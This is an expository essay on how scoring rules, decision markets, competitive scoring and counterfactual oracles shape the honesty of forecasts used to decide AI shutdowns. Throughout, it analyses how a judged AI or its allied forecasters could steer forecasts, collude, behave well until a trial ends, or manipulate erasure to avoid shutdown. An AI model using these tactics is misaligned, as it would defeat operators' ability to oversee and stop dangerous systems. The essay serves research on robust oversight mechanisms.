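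The two standards come apart in the shutdown lottery. The expected Brier penalty for announcing p is f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p², which simplifies to 0.3 − 0.9p + 1.6p². It is lowest at p = 0.9/3.2, or about 0.281, where the true probability is about 0.216. The penalty is also the sum of two parts, the squared error (p − f(p))² and the unpredictability of the outcome, f(p)(1 − f(p)):

| Announced forecast | True probability | Chance of shutdown | Squared error | Unpredictability | Expected penalty |
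|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.231 | 0.231 | 23.1% | 0 | 0.1775 | 0.1775 |
| 0.281 | 0.216 | 28.1% | 0.0043 | 0.1691 | 0.1734 |

The forecaster doesn't care whether the AI runs, but it overstates the risk by 6.6 percentage points, which raises the chance of shutdown by 5 points. It loses 0.0043 through inaccuracy and gains 0.0084 because the outcome becomes easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the second effect *steering*, as opposed to *learning*. When incidents are rarer, the exaggeration is smaller in absolute terms but larger relative to the true probability. If the AI's risk when running were 1% instead of 30%, the best report would be about 1.5%, which is 50% higher than the true probability.

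The hard threshold worsens the problem. A forecaster who announces exactly 0.2 gets the AI switched off and receives a penalty of 0.2² = 0.04. If the AI's risk is 5%, an honest forecast would leave it running, as the operators intended, but the expected penalty would be higher, at 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The forecaster therefore does better by announcing 0.2, as with any AI whose risk is above about 4.2%. Scoring forecasters this way effectively lowers the shutdown threshold from 20% to about 4.2%.

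The direction of the lie depends on how people react. Under the Brier score, the best report, if it lies strictly between 0 and 1, satisfies

announced probability − true probability = (slope of f) × (announced probability − 0.5)

In the lottery, the slope is −0.3 because a higher forecast lowers the risk, so the forecaster overstates a risk below 50%. If forecasts were self-fulfilling, the slope would be positive and the forecaster would understate such a risk. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, finds this understatement in a model where the true probability moves towards the forecast. For example, if the true probability starts at 0.3 and moves a quarter of the way to the forecast, the best report is 0.2, and the true probability becomes 0.275.

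Chan also considers audits that fine a forecaster for misreporting. In the example just given, an expected fine of half the squared misreport moves the best report from 0.2 to 0.25, and a fine ten times as large moves it to about 0.29. But Chan proves that under a strictly proper scoring rule, no fine of this kind makes the honest report exactly optimal unless the probability is 0.5 or the outcome is certain. Paying the forecaster a flat fee and auditing it would work, since it would then gain nothing by steering the outcome. The auditor would need to know something about the true probability, though, and Chan doesn't know how to fine an algorithm.

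### How general the problem is

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that when a forecast influences its own outcome, the best-scoring report is usually dishonest. The paper uses a reaction function to describe how the outcome's probability depends on the report, and a report is a fixed point if it equals the probability that results from it. It proves that for any strictly proper scoring rule and any forecast strictly between 0 and 1, there is a reaction function with that forecast as its only fixed point under which some other report scores better. It also proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, if a smooth reaction function is drawn at random, the chance that an optimal report between 0 and 1 is a fixed point is zero.

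Near a fixed point, the penalty for inaccuracy grows with the square of a lie's size, while the benefit from shifting the outcome grows in proportion to its size. Some small lie will therefore benefit the forecaster unless the forecast has no influence on the outcome at that point or the forecaster gains nothing by shifting the outcome, as at 0.5 under the Brier score.

Oesterheld and colleagues also show that the error in the report is at most the steepest slope of f times a number that depends on the scoring rule. For a yes-or-no event under the Brier score, the error is at most half the steepest slope, so if that slope is 0.1, the forecast is never off by more than 5 percentage points. The logarithmic score has a tighter limit, about 0.22 times the slope, but switching to it in the shutdown lottery only moves the best report from 0.281 to about 0.275. Operators could reduce the error by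 reacting less to forecasts, but the forecasts would then be less useful for stopping dangerous systems.

A better scoring rule can in principle make the error arbitrarily small when there are only two outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues use rules whose penalty for a small misreport grows exponentially with the forecast. Keeping the error in the lottery to one percentage point with such a rule requires a penalty about 150 times as large near a forecast of 2/3 as near 1/2. They prove that the penalty must vary enormously under any rule that guarantees such a small error, and they warn that a model trained on one might predict poorly wherever the penalty is small.

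No scoring rule gives such a guarantee for three or more outcomes, such as "no incident", "minor incident" and "serious incident". With three outcomes, there are always different reports that would earn the same expected score if honest. Oesterheld and colleagues construct a reaction function under which switching from one such report to another makes the outcome more favourable to the forecaster, giving it a reason to switch even though the new report is less accurate. When the forecaster's influence is small, the smallest error that any rule can guarantee grows at least in proportion to that influence.

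Their simulations suggest that the errors are often substantial. They generated 1,000 random linear reaction functions with five outcomes and found the best report under the Brier score for 948 of them. The Euclidean distance between the report and the true probabilities averaged 0.100, with a median of 0.076. The error was larger when the correct forecast was lopsided, and this mattered somewhat more than the strength of the forecaster's influence. These are toy models, and nobody knows what the reaction functions of real AI companies look like.

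### Training a forecaster to stop at a fixed point

Some training methods avoid this problem because they do not reward the forecaster for its effect on the outcome. The simplest is to retrain the forecaster repeatedly on the outcomes its last forecast produced. In the shutdown lottery, a forecaster that starts at 0.3 observes an incident rate of 0.21. It then announces 0.21 and observes 0.237, and the next rate is 0.229, as the sequence approaches 0.231. Each round cuts the remaining error to 30% of its previous size. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the general theorem, which guarantees convergence to a single stable point as long as the world does not respond too strongly to the model.

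Ordinary training on one outcome at a time has a similar effect. After each event, training adjusts the forecast towards what happened. The average adjustment is proportional to f(p) − p, which is zero only at a fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues show that forecasts also end up at or near fixed points when the forecaster is compared with rivals on the outcomes its own forecasts produced, or when the forecasts come from a prediction market in which each trader is too small to move the price much.

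But small changes to the training bring the incentive back. If developers use reinforcement learning to try out different forecasts and reinforce the ones that score best, the forecaster in the lottery will move to 0.281. Selecting forecasters by their track record in deployment, which Bengio and colleagues warn against, can have the same effect. Oesterheld and colleagues add that, on new questions, a trained model may pursue a different objective from the one its training rewarded.

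The convergence results also assume that the world reacts to a given forecast the same way every time. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that the environment has no memory in the basic theory, but an AI being judged may well remember earlier rounds. If it learned how its forecaster updates, it could behave well in the early rounds, wait for the forecast to settle at a low number, and then behave differently.

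### Choosing among several correct forecasts

Honest forecasting doesn't settle what to announce when there are several fixed points. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide from the prediction whether to withdraw their money. The reaction function is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Suppose a newspaper's forecast of a bank run changes the chance of the run, and the function from the published forecast to the resulting chance has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The newspaper could announce a 10% chance or a 90% chance and be right either way, although its readers would much prefer the first.

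A forecaster scored by the Brier penalty would prefer the fixed points at 0.1 and 0.9, where the expected penalty is 0.09, to the one at 0.6, where it is 0.24. It would be indifferent between the first two, even though a bank run is unlikely at 0.1 and likely at 0.9. If it may also announce numbers that aren't fixed points, its best report is that a run is certain. Publishing that report in the newspaper would make the true probability of a run 94.6% and reduce the expected penalty to 0.054, so the forecast would be nearly right because it had caused the run.

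A forecaster trained by repeated correction has no such preference, but its final forecast depends on its initial one. In the bank example, a forecaster that starts slightly below 0.6 drifts down to 0.1, and one that starts slightly above 0.6 drifts up to 0.9.

This gives an AI under evaluation a reason to influence the forecaster's first impression. Suppose a forecaster predicts whether a company will shut an AI down, and managers are more willing to back a shutdown if they expect one, with the same reaction function as in the bank example. If the forecaster's first impression is a 0.65 probability of shutdown, the final forecast will be 0.9. If the AI can lower that first impression to 0.55, perhaps with one well-timed success, the final forecast will be 0.1. If the AI assigns a utility of 10 to continuation and 0 to shutdown, this shift of ten percentage points raises its expected utility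 from 1 to 9.

The final forecast would be correct in both cases, so its accuracy would not expose the manipulation. The AI could also influence how the managers react to the forecast instead of changing the first impression. If it persuaded a few of them not to base their decisions on the forecast, the tipping point might move above 0.65, and the same first impression would then lead to a low forecast. When operators ask an AI to predict its own shutdown, it does not need these indirect methods, because it can announce whichever correct forecast it prefers.

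### Reporting a set of probabilities

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, proposes to remove an oracle's freedom to choose among several self-fulfilling answers. The oracle, an AI that only answers questions, would report a set of probabilities determined by a fixed rule instead of a single number. Heitzig accepts that the answer will influence the world, since people consult an oracle to act on what it tells them, and prefers this to asking what would happen if nobody learned the answer.

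Readers who receive a set may narrow it down and act on only part of it. Heitzig therefore calls a set *strongly self-consistent* if it contains exactly the probabilities that could result from readers acting on the whole set or on any part of it. The oracle reports the smallest such set, which one can build up from nothing:

1. Start with the baseline, the probability of the event if the oracle gives no answer.
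2. Work out the probability that would result if readers acted on that number, and add it to the set.
3. Do the same for every combination of numbers now in the set, and continue until nothing new appears.

If the process needs infinitely many rounds, one also adds the numbers that the results approach. The rule forces every number into the set, so the oracle has nothing to choose. The Knaster–Tarski theorem, which is about ordered collections, guarantees that a smallest set always exists. If the answer doesn't influence the event, the set contains only the ordinary forecast.

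In Heitzig's main example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer too. Announcing either 0.1 or 0.9 makes that forecast correct. Announcing 0.8 does too, but 0.8 is an unstable tipping point. Without an announcement, the chance of success is 0.4. Heitzig also assumes that announcing a wide range of probabilities unsettles the founder and pulls the chance of success back towards 0.4. The smallest self-consistent set then contains everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus a few scattered points up to 0.40. It excludes 0.8 and 0.9 because the process starts below the tipping point and never gets past it.

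A more even-handed version includes every fixed point from the start. Its answer, the whole range from 0.10 to 0.90, treats the hopeful and gloomy outcomes alike but would be of little use to the founder. Heitzig regards the choice between the two versions as a real modelling decision. The designers still have to make it, but they do so in advance, which is better than leaving it to the oracle.

Heitzig proves that if the oracle may report only unbroken ranges, the smallest range runs from the baseline to the fixed point reached by repeatedly correcting the forecast from that baseline. The proof assumes that a higher forecast never lowers the true probability, and that announcing a range never provokes a reaction outside those that the individual numbers in it would provoke.

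Heitzig's rule prevents the forecaster from choosing the answer, but it does not prevent the judged system from influencing the baseline. In the managers example, a baseline of 0.61 gives the range 0.61 to 0.9, while a baseline of 0.59 gives 0.1 to 0.59. An AI that can slightly change what managers would do without a forecast can therefore replace an alarming answer with a fairly reassuring one.

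Estimating the set is also difficult because the oracle has to predict how people would react to every answer it might give, but it only has data on how they react to the answer it does give. Heitzig suggests training a network to predict the outcomes of hypothetical answers and using a separate search to assemble the set, so that the network is never rewarded for which answer the search selects. Heitzig leaves open how to estimate reactions to answers that nobody has received.

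### A set that straddles the shutdown threshold

Forecasts that trigger shutdowns do not meet the conditions of the theorem about ranges, because a higher forecast lowers the risk. Heitzig's method can still give a useful answer if people react gradually. Suppose the operators in the shutdown lottery respond to the midpoint of any range they receive, and leave the AI running if they receive no answer. The baseline is 0.3, the next values are 0.21 and 0.237, and all later values fall between those two. The oracle would report a range from 0.21 to 0.30, which includes the fixed point of 0.231. If the operators instead kept the AI off when they had no answer, the baseline would be 0 and the range would be 0 to 0.30.

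The method is much less helpful with a hard threshold, as with the operators who switch the AI off at 0.2. If they get no answer, they leave it running, so the set includes 0.3. If they act on 0.3, they switch it off, so the set also includes 0. If they act on 0, they leave it running, which leads back to 0.3. The smallest self-consistent set is therefore {0, 0.3}, with one number on each side of the threshold. The set is self-consistent whether the operators respond to it by switching the AI off or by leaving it on, so it does not help them decide.

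Operators need a further rule for acting on sets. For the similar case of a guardrail, Heitzig suggests looking at the upper end of the range, which allows a choice between going ahead, holding back and deferring the decision. Operators who shut down whenever the upper end reaches 0.2 would always switch this AI off. That rule is cautious, but anyone who wanted a harmless AI shut down could bring that about by widening the range. If operators instead sent every range that straddles 0.2 to a human reviewer, an AI facing a range of 0.25 to 0.35 would gain by stretching it below 0.2, as long as it expected to persuade the reviewer.

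The operators also can't tell from the set {0, 0.3} which number goes with which decision, and that is the fact that matters most to them. To learn that the risk is 0.3 if they leave the AI running and 0 if they switch it off, they would have to ask for a separate forecast for each option.

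## Forecasts about an option that is not taken

Asking for two forecasts, one for continued operation and one for shutdown, also seems to solve the problem of forecasts that alter their own outcomes. These *conditional forecasts* take the operators' reaction as given, so both can be right whatever they do.

The operators can take only one option, so they can check only one forecast. If a forecaster warns that the AI will cause a disaster and the operators shut it down, nobody learns whether the warning was true. False reassurance is easier to catch, because the AI keeps running and its conduct can show that the forecast was wrong.

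### Why a false alarm can pay

Othman and Sandholm formalised this problem in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). Their decision maker always takes the option with the best forecast. They proved that no symmetric scoring rule can guarantee that a single forecaster leads this decision maker to the best option. A scoring rule is *symmetric* if it depends only on the probabilities the forecaster gave, and not on which outcomes the decision maker likes.

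*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) recounts their example. The forecaster's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so scores are negative and closer to zero is better. The first option leads to a good outcome with probability 0.5, and the second with probability 0.25. To apply this to shutdown, suppose the first option is to keep running an AI that schedules cargo at a port, the second is to shut it down, and the good outcome is that the port clears its backlog this month.

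| Forecast for continuation | Forecast for shutdown | Operators' choice | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (honest) | 0.25 (honest) | Continue | log 0.5 ≈ −0.693 |
| 0.2 (false) | 0.25 (honest) | Shut down | 0.25 log 0.25 + 0.75 log 0.75 ≈ −0.562 |

The forecaster scores better if it talks the operators out of keeping the AI, which is the better option, because the backlog is easier to predict without the AI. The forecaster isn't penalized for the false 0.2, since the operators never test it.

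When an option has two possible outcomes, the result is easier to predict the further each outcome's probability is from 50%. Shutdown is often easier to predict than continuation, because an AI that is off will almost certainly not cause an incident.

The bias can also favour a harmful AI. Suppose an AI that helps to run a power grid damages equipment in 95% of months, and shutting it down would carry a 50% chance of damage while engineers relearned the manual controls. An honest forecaster gets the AI shut down and expects a log score of −0.693. A forecaster who falsely claims that a shutdown would cause damage 96% of the time keeps the AI running and expects −0.199. With a forecaster like this, an AI is more likely to be kept running if it is predictable, even if it is predictably harmful.

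Hudson gives the example of an intensive care unit that must decide whether to give a patient extra care, which would cut the risk of death from 90% to 20%. A forecaster scores best by claiming that extra care would raise the risk above 90%. The staff then withhold it, and the patient probably dies, as the forecaster predicted.

Markets used to make decisions have a related problem. In a *prediction market*, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event occurs, so the price serves as a forecast. The economist Robin Hanson proposed *decision markets*, which have a separate market for each option and cancel all trades on options that the decision maker does not take. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes a manager choosing between two developers. The markets give developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance.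 An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. If the manager hires B, the expert earns nothing because the expert has not improved B's forecast. The expert does better by raising A's forecast to 70% and pushing B's below that, so that the manager hires A and the expert is paid for improving A's forecast.

In a market about an AI, a trader with inside knowledge of how the AI will behave can profit from that knowledge only if the AI keeps running. The trader therefore has a reason to make shutdown look worse than it is, which is the opposite of the bias in the port example.

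### Sometimes taking the worse-looking option

Lying about the rejected option becomes risky if the operators sometimes take it anyway. Chen and colleagues propose that the decision maker give every option some probability, draw one at random, and divide the forecaster's score by the probability of the option drawn. Suppose the port's operators take the better-looking option 99% of the time and the other one 1% of the time. The forecast for the worse-looking option is then scored only one time in a hundred, but its score is multiplied by 100. Each forecast therefore has an average weight of 1, and the forecaster gains nothing by changing the odds of each option being taken. Honest forecasts score −0.693 − 0.562 = −1.255 on average, while the false forecast of 0.2 lowers the total to −1.478.

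Chen and colleagues also prove that a scoring rule can make honesty about every option strictly best only if each option has some chance of being selected. If an option has no chance, the operators cannot reward one belief about it over another.

The drawback is that the operators must sometimes run an AI that looks dangerous. They can make this very rare, but then the payments grow. At a probability of one in a million, the rule multiplies the score by a million, and Chen and colleagues show that the decision maker's worst-case loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. A fixed budget therefore sets a minimum probability. If the score could cost the operators $1,000 before it is multiplied, and they have $100,000, they must take each option at least 1% of the time. Hudson adds that training a model this way would take an enormous amount of data, since the model would see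 a one-in-a-million option only about once in a million decisions.

The operators also have to keep their word. Chen and colleagues concede that a manager who has just learned which developer is slower will not hire that person on the roll of a die, and they call such a commitment "simply not credible". A forecaster who expects the operators to back out can again lie without risk. Operators might find it easier to commit to a short, closely supervised trial of the AI, but they would then be checking a forecast about the trial, and an AI that recognised the trial could behave well until it ended.

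### Paying the forecaster by results

The operators could instead give the forecaster a share in the success of their own goals. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* studies an expert who recommends an action and predicts its results, knowing that the decision maker will follow the recommendation. It shows that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the decision maker's utility.

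At the port, the operators might offer 100 shares, each paying $1 if the backlog clears, at prices of 1 cent, 2 cents and so on up to $1. A forecaster that recommends continuation expects each share to pay 50 cents, so it buys all the shares that cost less and expects a profit of $12.25. If it recommended shutdown, it would expect each share to pay 25 cents and its profit to be only $3. It therefore recommends continuation, and the operators can tell from the number of shares it buys how likely it thinks the backlog is to clear.

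Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a rule that never rewards a bad recommendation can strictly reward honesty only about the best action and its expected utility. When there are two outcomes, the expected utility also gives the probability of each. With three, it may not. If the operators value a cleared backlog at 1, an uneventful failure at 0.5 and a serious accident at 0, an expected utility of 0.5 could mean a certain uneventful failure or an even chance of a cleared backlog and a serious accident. Adding a reward for accurate forecasts of accidents would again give the expert a reason to recommend a worse action. In one of the paper's examples, the best action has several equally likely outcomes and another action has a single bad one. An expert rewarded by the Brier score recommends the bad action because its outcome is certain.

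Operators could avoid this problem by using two forecasters. One would recommend an option in return for shares, and the other, rewarded for accuracy, would make a detailed forecast once it could no longer change the decision.

The more serious difficulty is that the operators must measure how well things went. Hudson notes that people often cannot specify their utility, and that the outcome may change what they want or what they can report. This matters a great deal when deciding whether to keep an AI running. If the AI would falsify the port's records, a forecaster paid according to those records would recommend keeping it.

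Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems* (2020) notes that sharing utility does not work if the expert cannot be liable for negative results. If shutdown is worth zero and the forecaster bears no loss from a disaster, it would recommend continuation whenever there was any chance of a good result. The paper also considers experts who have to do costly research, when the decision maker does not know what the research costs. In that case, the contract with the best worst-case guarantee pays a single expert half of the profit.

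### Scoring two forecasters against each other

Hudson's solution uses two forecasters, each of which predicts the result of every option. After the operators have acted, each forecaster receives its own score minus its rival's. If the operators choose an option that is easier to predict, both forecasters predict it better, so the advantage cancels out. Where the two disagree about an option, the operators act on the more favourable forecast. This solution requires neither a measure of utility nor a willingness to take terrible options.

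The proof shows that whenever a set of reports leads to the wrong choice, at least one forecaster has a reason to change its report. The port example illustrates the steps.

1. If both forecasters are honest, the AI continues and each scores 0.
2. Suppose both understate continuation at 0.2, so that the operators shut the AI down. Each still scores 0. But either could report the true 0.5, which would keep the AI running and beat the rival by 0.223.
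3. Suppose both overstate shutdown at 0.9. Either could report the true 0.25 instead. The operators would still act on the rival's 0.9, and the honest forecaster would win by 1.19.

Hudson proves that whenever neither forecaster can gain by changing its report, the operators take the option they would have chosen with full knowledge, and both forecasts for that option are honest. Hudson also proves that no other kind of symmetric scoring rule can achieve this, and therefore concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

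Forecasts for rejected options can still be somewhat wrong. A forecaster gains nothing by lying about them, and a very large error is risky because the rival forecaster could persuade the operators to take that option, which would expose the error. If shutdown is best, the operators learn that they should shut the AI down but may not learn exactly how dangerous it was. To get more accurate forecasts, they can choose between options at random. With two forecasters, they can limit the random choice to options they would accept if they knew the truth, so they never have to run an AI that they would consider catastrophic.

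The options also need to be specific. "Continue" might mean running the AI with or without internet access, and a forecaster could influence which of these the operators chose. Hudson shows that the operators can search a long list of specific options by repeatedly splitting it in half and asking for forecasts about each half. With 1,024 options, this takes ten comparisons.

### The toy experiments

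Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialised neural network set the true probabilities. A simulated decision maker with random preferences chose among the actions, favouring those whose forecasts looked better. Hudson deliberately made manipulation easy to learn by letting training adjust the forecaster according to how its forecasts changed the decision.

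A model trained alone in this way became very accurate about the actions the decision maker took, because it steered the decision maker towards predictable ones. Its accuracy across all the actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's utility stopped improving. Hudson compared this training with two kinds of competitive training. In one, the model competed against a fixed copy of itself that made identical predictions. In the other, randomly disabling parts of the model's network produced two slightly different predictions. Accuracy and utility kept rising under both kinds.

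Another experiment started with a model that had already learned to manipulate. Competition between two differing predictions removed the manipulation faster and more completely than taking away the incentive. The results changed little when Hudson used the Brier score, averaged the forecasts, or added more forecasters.

These results are encouraging, but the setting was very simple. The simulated decision maker also chose at random, with a higher probability of picking actions that looked better, whereas Hudson's main theorem is about one who always takes the best-looking option. The experiments therefore support the general method more than they test that theorem.

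### Unequal knowledge and collusion

The theorem assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities. Suppose instead that only one does, and its rival wrongly puts the port's chances at 0.4 with the AI and 0.45 without it. If the informed forecaster reports the truth, the operators keep the AI running and the forecaster wins by 0.020. If it instead copies the rival's 0.4 for continuation but still honestly reports 0.25 for shutdown, the operators shut the AI down because of the rival's mistaken 0.45, and the informed forecaster wins by 0.086. It gains by understating the port's chances with the AI, which leads the operators to choose the option its rival is more wrong about.

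Two copies of the same model would know the same things, so Hudson is less concerned about unequal knowledge between them. But copies may coordinate more easily. Coordination is harmless if they care only about their scores, because the scores add up to zero and the pair cannot raise their combined total. An earlier version of Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) shows that cooperation can help when the operators average three or more forecasts. If ten forecasters all put a good AI's chances at 0.1, no single one can move the average enough to save it, but nine acting together can correct the error and raise their own scores by lowering the tenth's.

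Collusion is dangerous when the forecasters share a goal other than scoring well. If both want the AI to survive, they can tell the same lie and each still scores 0 under competitive scoring, whereas a single forecaster would normally lose points by lying about an option that the operators then took.

### Forecasters with a stake in the AI

Chen and colleagues exclude forecasters who have a stake in the decision, and Hudson assumes that forecasters care only about their scores, so neither guarantee holds if the AI being judged or its allies make the forecasts. In the port example with random choice, a forecaster can get the AI shut down 99% of the time by reporting slightly less than 0.25 for continuation. This lowers its expected score by about 0.144 points, so it will lie if a shutdown is worth more than about 0.15 points to it.

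Hudson's rule of acting on the more favourable forecast gives an ally of the AI even more power. If the port's numbers were reversed, the chance of success would be 25% with the AI and 50% without it. One ally could then keep the AI running against an honest rival by reporting just over 0.5 for continuation, and would lose only about 0.13. Paying by results resists this manipulation better, because the operators can offer shares large enough to outweigh a known stake. Those shares could be unaffordable if the AI values its survival very highly.

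Some forecasters can also influence the outcome they forecast. In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) give the example of a company's internal market on whether a product launch will succeed. Such a market can reward forecasters for sabotaging the launch. They look for scoring rules under which nobody gains by making things worse for the organisation that pays for the forecasts.

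A simple version adds a bonus to the Brier score. A forecaster who predicts a 90% chance of an incident receives a penalty of 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it does not, and so has a reason to cause one. A bonus of 1 when there is no incident removes that reason, whatever the forecast, but every forecaster needs the bonus, so the cost grows with their number. More generally, Shi and colleagues prove that a safe mechanism with n forecasters can cost on the order of n times as much as an ordinary one in the worst case.

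If the forecasts also control a shutdown, a forecaster can collect the bonus by getting a useful AI switched off. To prevent this, the payment would have to reflect everything the operators value, including the AI's work, which brings back the problem of measuring utility. Competitive scoring cannot provide this protection, because the two scores always add up to zero and the forecasters cannot both gain from a good outcome. If they disagree, one of them may profit from an incident. For similar reasons, Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that a mechanism with several experts should not let any of them bet against the project.

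### Manipulating a market

*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) makes a more optimistic case for markets. It models a trader who wants the price to be near some target, while the other traders are unsure what the target is. The others allow for the average target, so it has no effect on the price. Greater uncertainty about the target can make prices more accurate on average, because informed traders can profit when a manipulator pushes the price away from the truth, which gives people a reason to become informed.

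Experiments give this some support. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues ran laboratory markets in which observers forecast the value of an asset from its price alone, and gave some traders a stake in those forecasts. Those traders tried to manipulate the price. Hanson's blog post *Rah Price Manipulators* reports that two laboratory studies confirmed the theory's predictions.

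The argument that traders will correct a manipulated price assumes that they get paid for doing so, but a decision market cancels trades about an option that is not taken. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an AI causes an incident while running, and the operators shut the AI down if the price reaches 20 cents. The true risk is 30%, but the AI's allies have pushed the price down to 10 cents. Informed traders buy, since each contract is worth 30 cents to them if the AI continues. They stop at 19 cents, because one more cent would trigger the shutdown and cancel their profits. The AI keeps running at a risk that the operators would not have accepted. Someone who wants a safe AI shut down has an even easier task, because the market cancels their losing trades if they can hold the price at or above 20 cents until it closes.

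*Rah Price Manipulators* treats manipulators as "noise traders", whose trades carry no information about the asset's value. An AI betting on its own conduct is different, since it may know its plans better than anyone else and can change them after placing a bet. *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets* (Di, Dimitrov and He, 2019) studies a market in which two traders can each influence the event they are betting on, at a cost to themselves. A judged system could do this very easily, because a single bad action may be enough to cause an incident.

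Operators might let the AI buy only contracts that pay when there is no incident. Its bets would then work like a deposit that it loses if it misbehaves. The deposit would deter only misconduct that the operators could detect, and only if the AI valued the money more than what it could gain from the misconduct.

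## Counterfactual oracles: rewarding only answers that nobody reads

A forecaster can gain from an inaccurate forecast when its score depends on how people respond to it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, therefore propose scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads. They assume a worst case in which the oracle making the forecasts is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible answers would get people to release it, and release would give it the highest possible reward. Their *counterfactual oracle* still has no reason to give that answer, because it gets a reward only when nobody sees its answer.

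### How the design works

Suppose people want a forecast of some quantity F, such as a company's profit next quarter.

1. The oracle gives a number, o.
2. A random draw decides whether *erasure* occurs. Its probability is small, say 1%.
3. Without erasure, the oracle shuts down at once with a reward of zero. Only then do people read the answer.
4. With erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system waits for the true value of F, compares it with o, and rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule.

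In symbols, the reward is R = I(E) × S(F, o), where I(E) is 1 if the erasure E occurs and 0 if it doesn't, and S is the scoring rule. The expected reward is therefore the probability of erasure times the expected score given erasure. If S is the Brier penalty with a minus sign, −(F − o)², then

expected score given E = −(variance of F given E) − (mean of F given E − o)²

The oracle's answer o cannot change the variance or the mean, because nobody reads it when E occurs. It can change only the last term, which is zero when o equals the mean of F given E. The best answer is therefore the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer, and the same is true under any other strictly proper scoring rule. An ordinary forecaster can also reduce the variance, which is why it exaggerates.

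An oracle's answer can affect its score through two causal paths. It affects the score directly, which rewards accuracy, and it can also affect the score by influencing readers and, through them, the outcome, which rewards steering. The design removes only the second path. When the answer is erased, there are no readers to influence. When people do read it, the reward is fixed at zero, so the outcome no longer affects the reward. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents this as a *twin network*, a diagram with an actual world and a counterfactual one side by side. The oracle's reward depends only on the counterfactual world, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual one. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) provides the graphical test behind this kind of argument and applies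 it to question-answering systems.

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the design with 26 fictional companies. If nobody reads the forecast, company number i makes a profit of 26 − i. If the forecast is public, the profit is 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. Company 20 would make 6 if nobody read the forecast, so the oracle should forecast 6. Publishing that forecast would raise the profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. A public forecast would come true only if it were 10.5, since 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

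Their oracle was a small neural network that learned only from erased episodes. Its error fell to zero in those episodes, but not in public ones. When its forecasts are public, a perfectly trained oracle would underestimate every company's value by 30% of its forecast, which gives a mean squared error of about 19. The experiment confirms that the training teaches the oracle to predict the value a company would have if nobody read the forecast. It provides little evidence about manipulation, because such a simple network could not plan to influence investors.

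### Forecasting a shutdown

Operators who are considering a shutdown want to know what the AI would do if they left it running. An ordinary public forecast can't always tell them. For example, if an AI has a 30% risk and its operators stop it at any forecast of 0.2 or more, no public forecast is correct. In that case, the correct answer for a counterfactual oracle is 0.3, if the operators let the AI run whenever erasure occurs. The oracle also has no reason to inflate a 5% risk to 20% to get an AI switched off.

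The oracle's answer depends entirely on what happens when that answer is erased unread. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if people try the treatment after an erasure. If operators switched the AI off whenever they had no forecast to read, the oracle would correctly report zero risk.

A less obvious mistake would be to rely on human judgement when the forecast is erased. Suppose an AI has a 90% chance of causing an incident if it runs, but is so plainly dangerous that a review committee without a forecast would stop it 95% of the time. The risk given erasure is then 0.9 × 0.05 = 4.5%, which the oracle reports. Operators who took this as the risk of running the AI would leave it on. A less dangerous AI, with a 30% risk that the committee never notices, would get a forecast of 30%.

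Someone therefore has to bear the risk of running AIs that a forecast might have stopped. If 1% of forecasts are erased unread, then out of a thousand AIs that each have a 30% risk of causing an incident, about ten would run because nobody read their forecasts, and about three of those would cause an incident. A lower erasure rate reduces the harm but leaves fewer outcomes to learn from, as with decision markets that sometimes choose the worse-looking option. Erasure makes the commitment somewhat easier to keep, because the operators don't have to run an AI after reading that it is dangerous. But they still could not responsibly use the method where a single incident would be catastrophic.

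*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which answers are erased only in the world that the oracle uses for planning. People can then read every real answer, and nobody has to run a dangerous AI to score a forecast. However, the oracle has to rely on its model of the world to predict what happens when an answer goes unread, with no outcomes from real erasures to correct its predictions.

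### Influence over erasure and scoring

The derivation assumes that the oracle can't affect the chance of erasure. If it can, the sign of the score matters. Under the Brier penalty, an honest forecast about the AI with a 30% risk scores −0.21 on average if there is an erasure and zero if there isn't, so the oracle does better if erasure never happens. Adding 1 to every score given after an erasure raises the average to 0.79, and the oracle then does better the more often erasure happens.

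With a 1% erasure rate, the oracle would gain only 0.0021 by abolishing erasure under the plain penalty, but about 0.78 by making erasure certain under the positive score. Penalties are therefore safer here, although they still give the oracle a small incentive to prevent erasure. Adding a bonus of 0.21 would make the oracle indifferent to erasure for this AI, but the same bonus would leave an expected score of about +0.16 for an AI with a 5% risk. Operators would therefore need to know the risk already to choose the right bonus.

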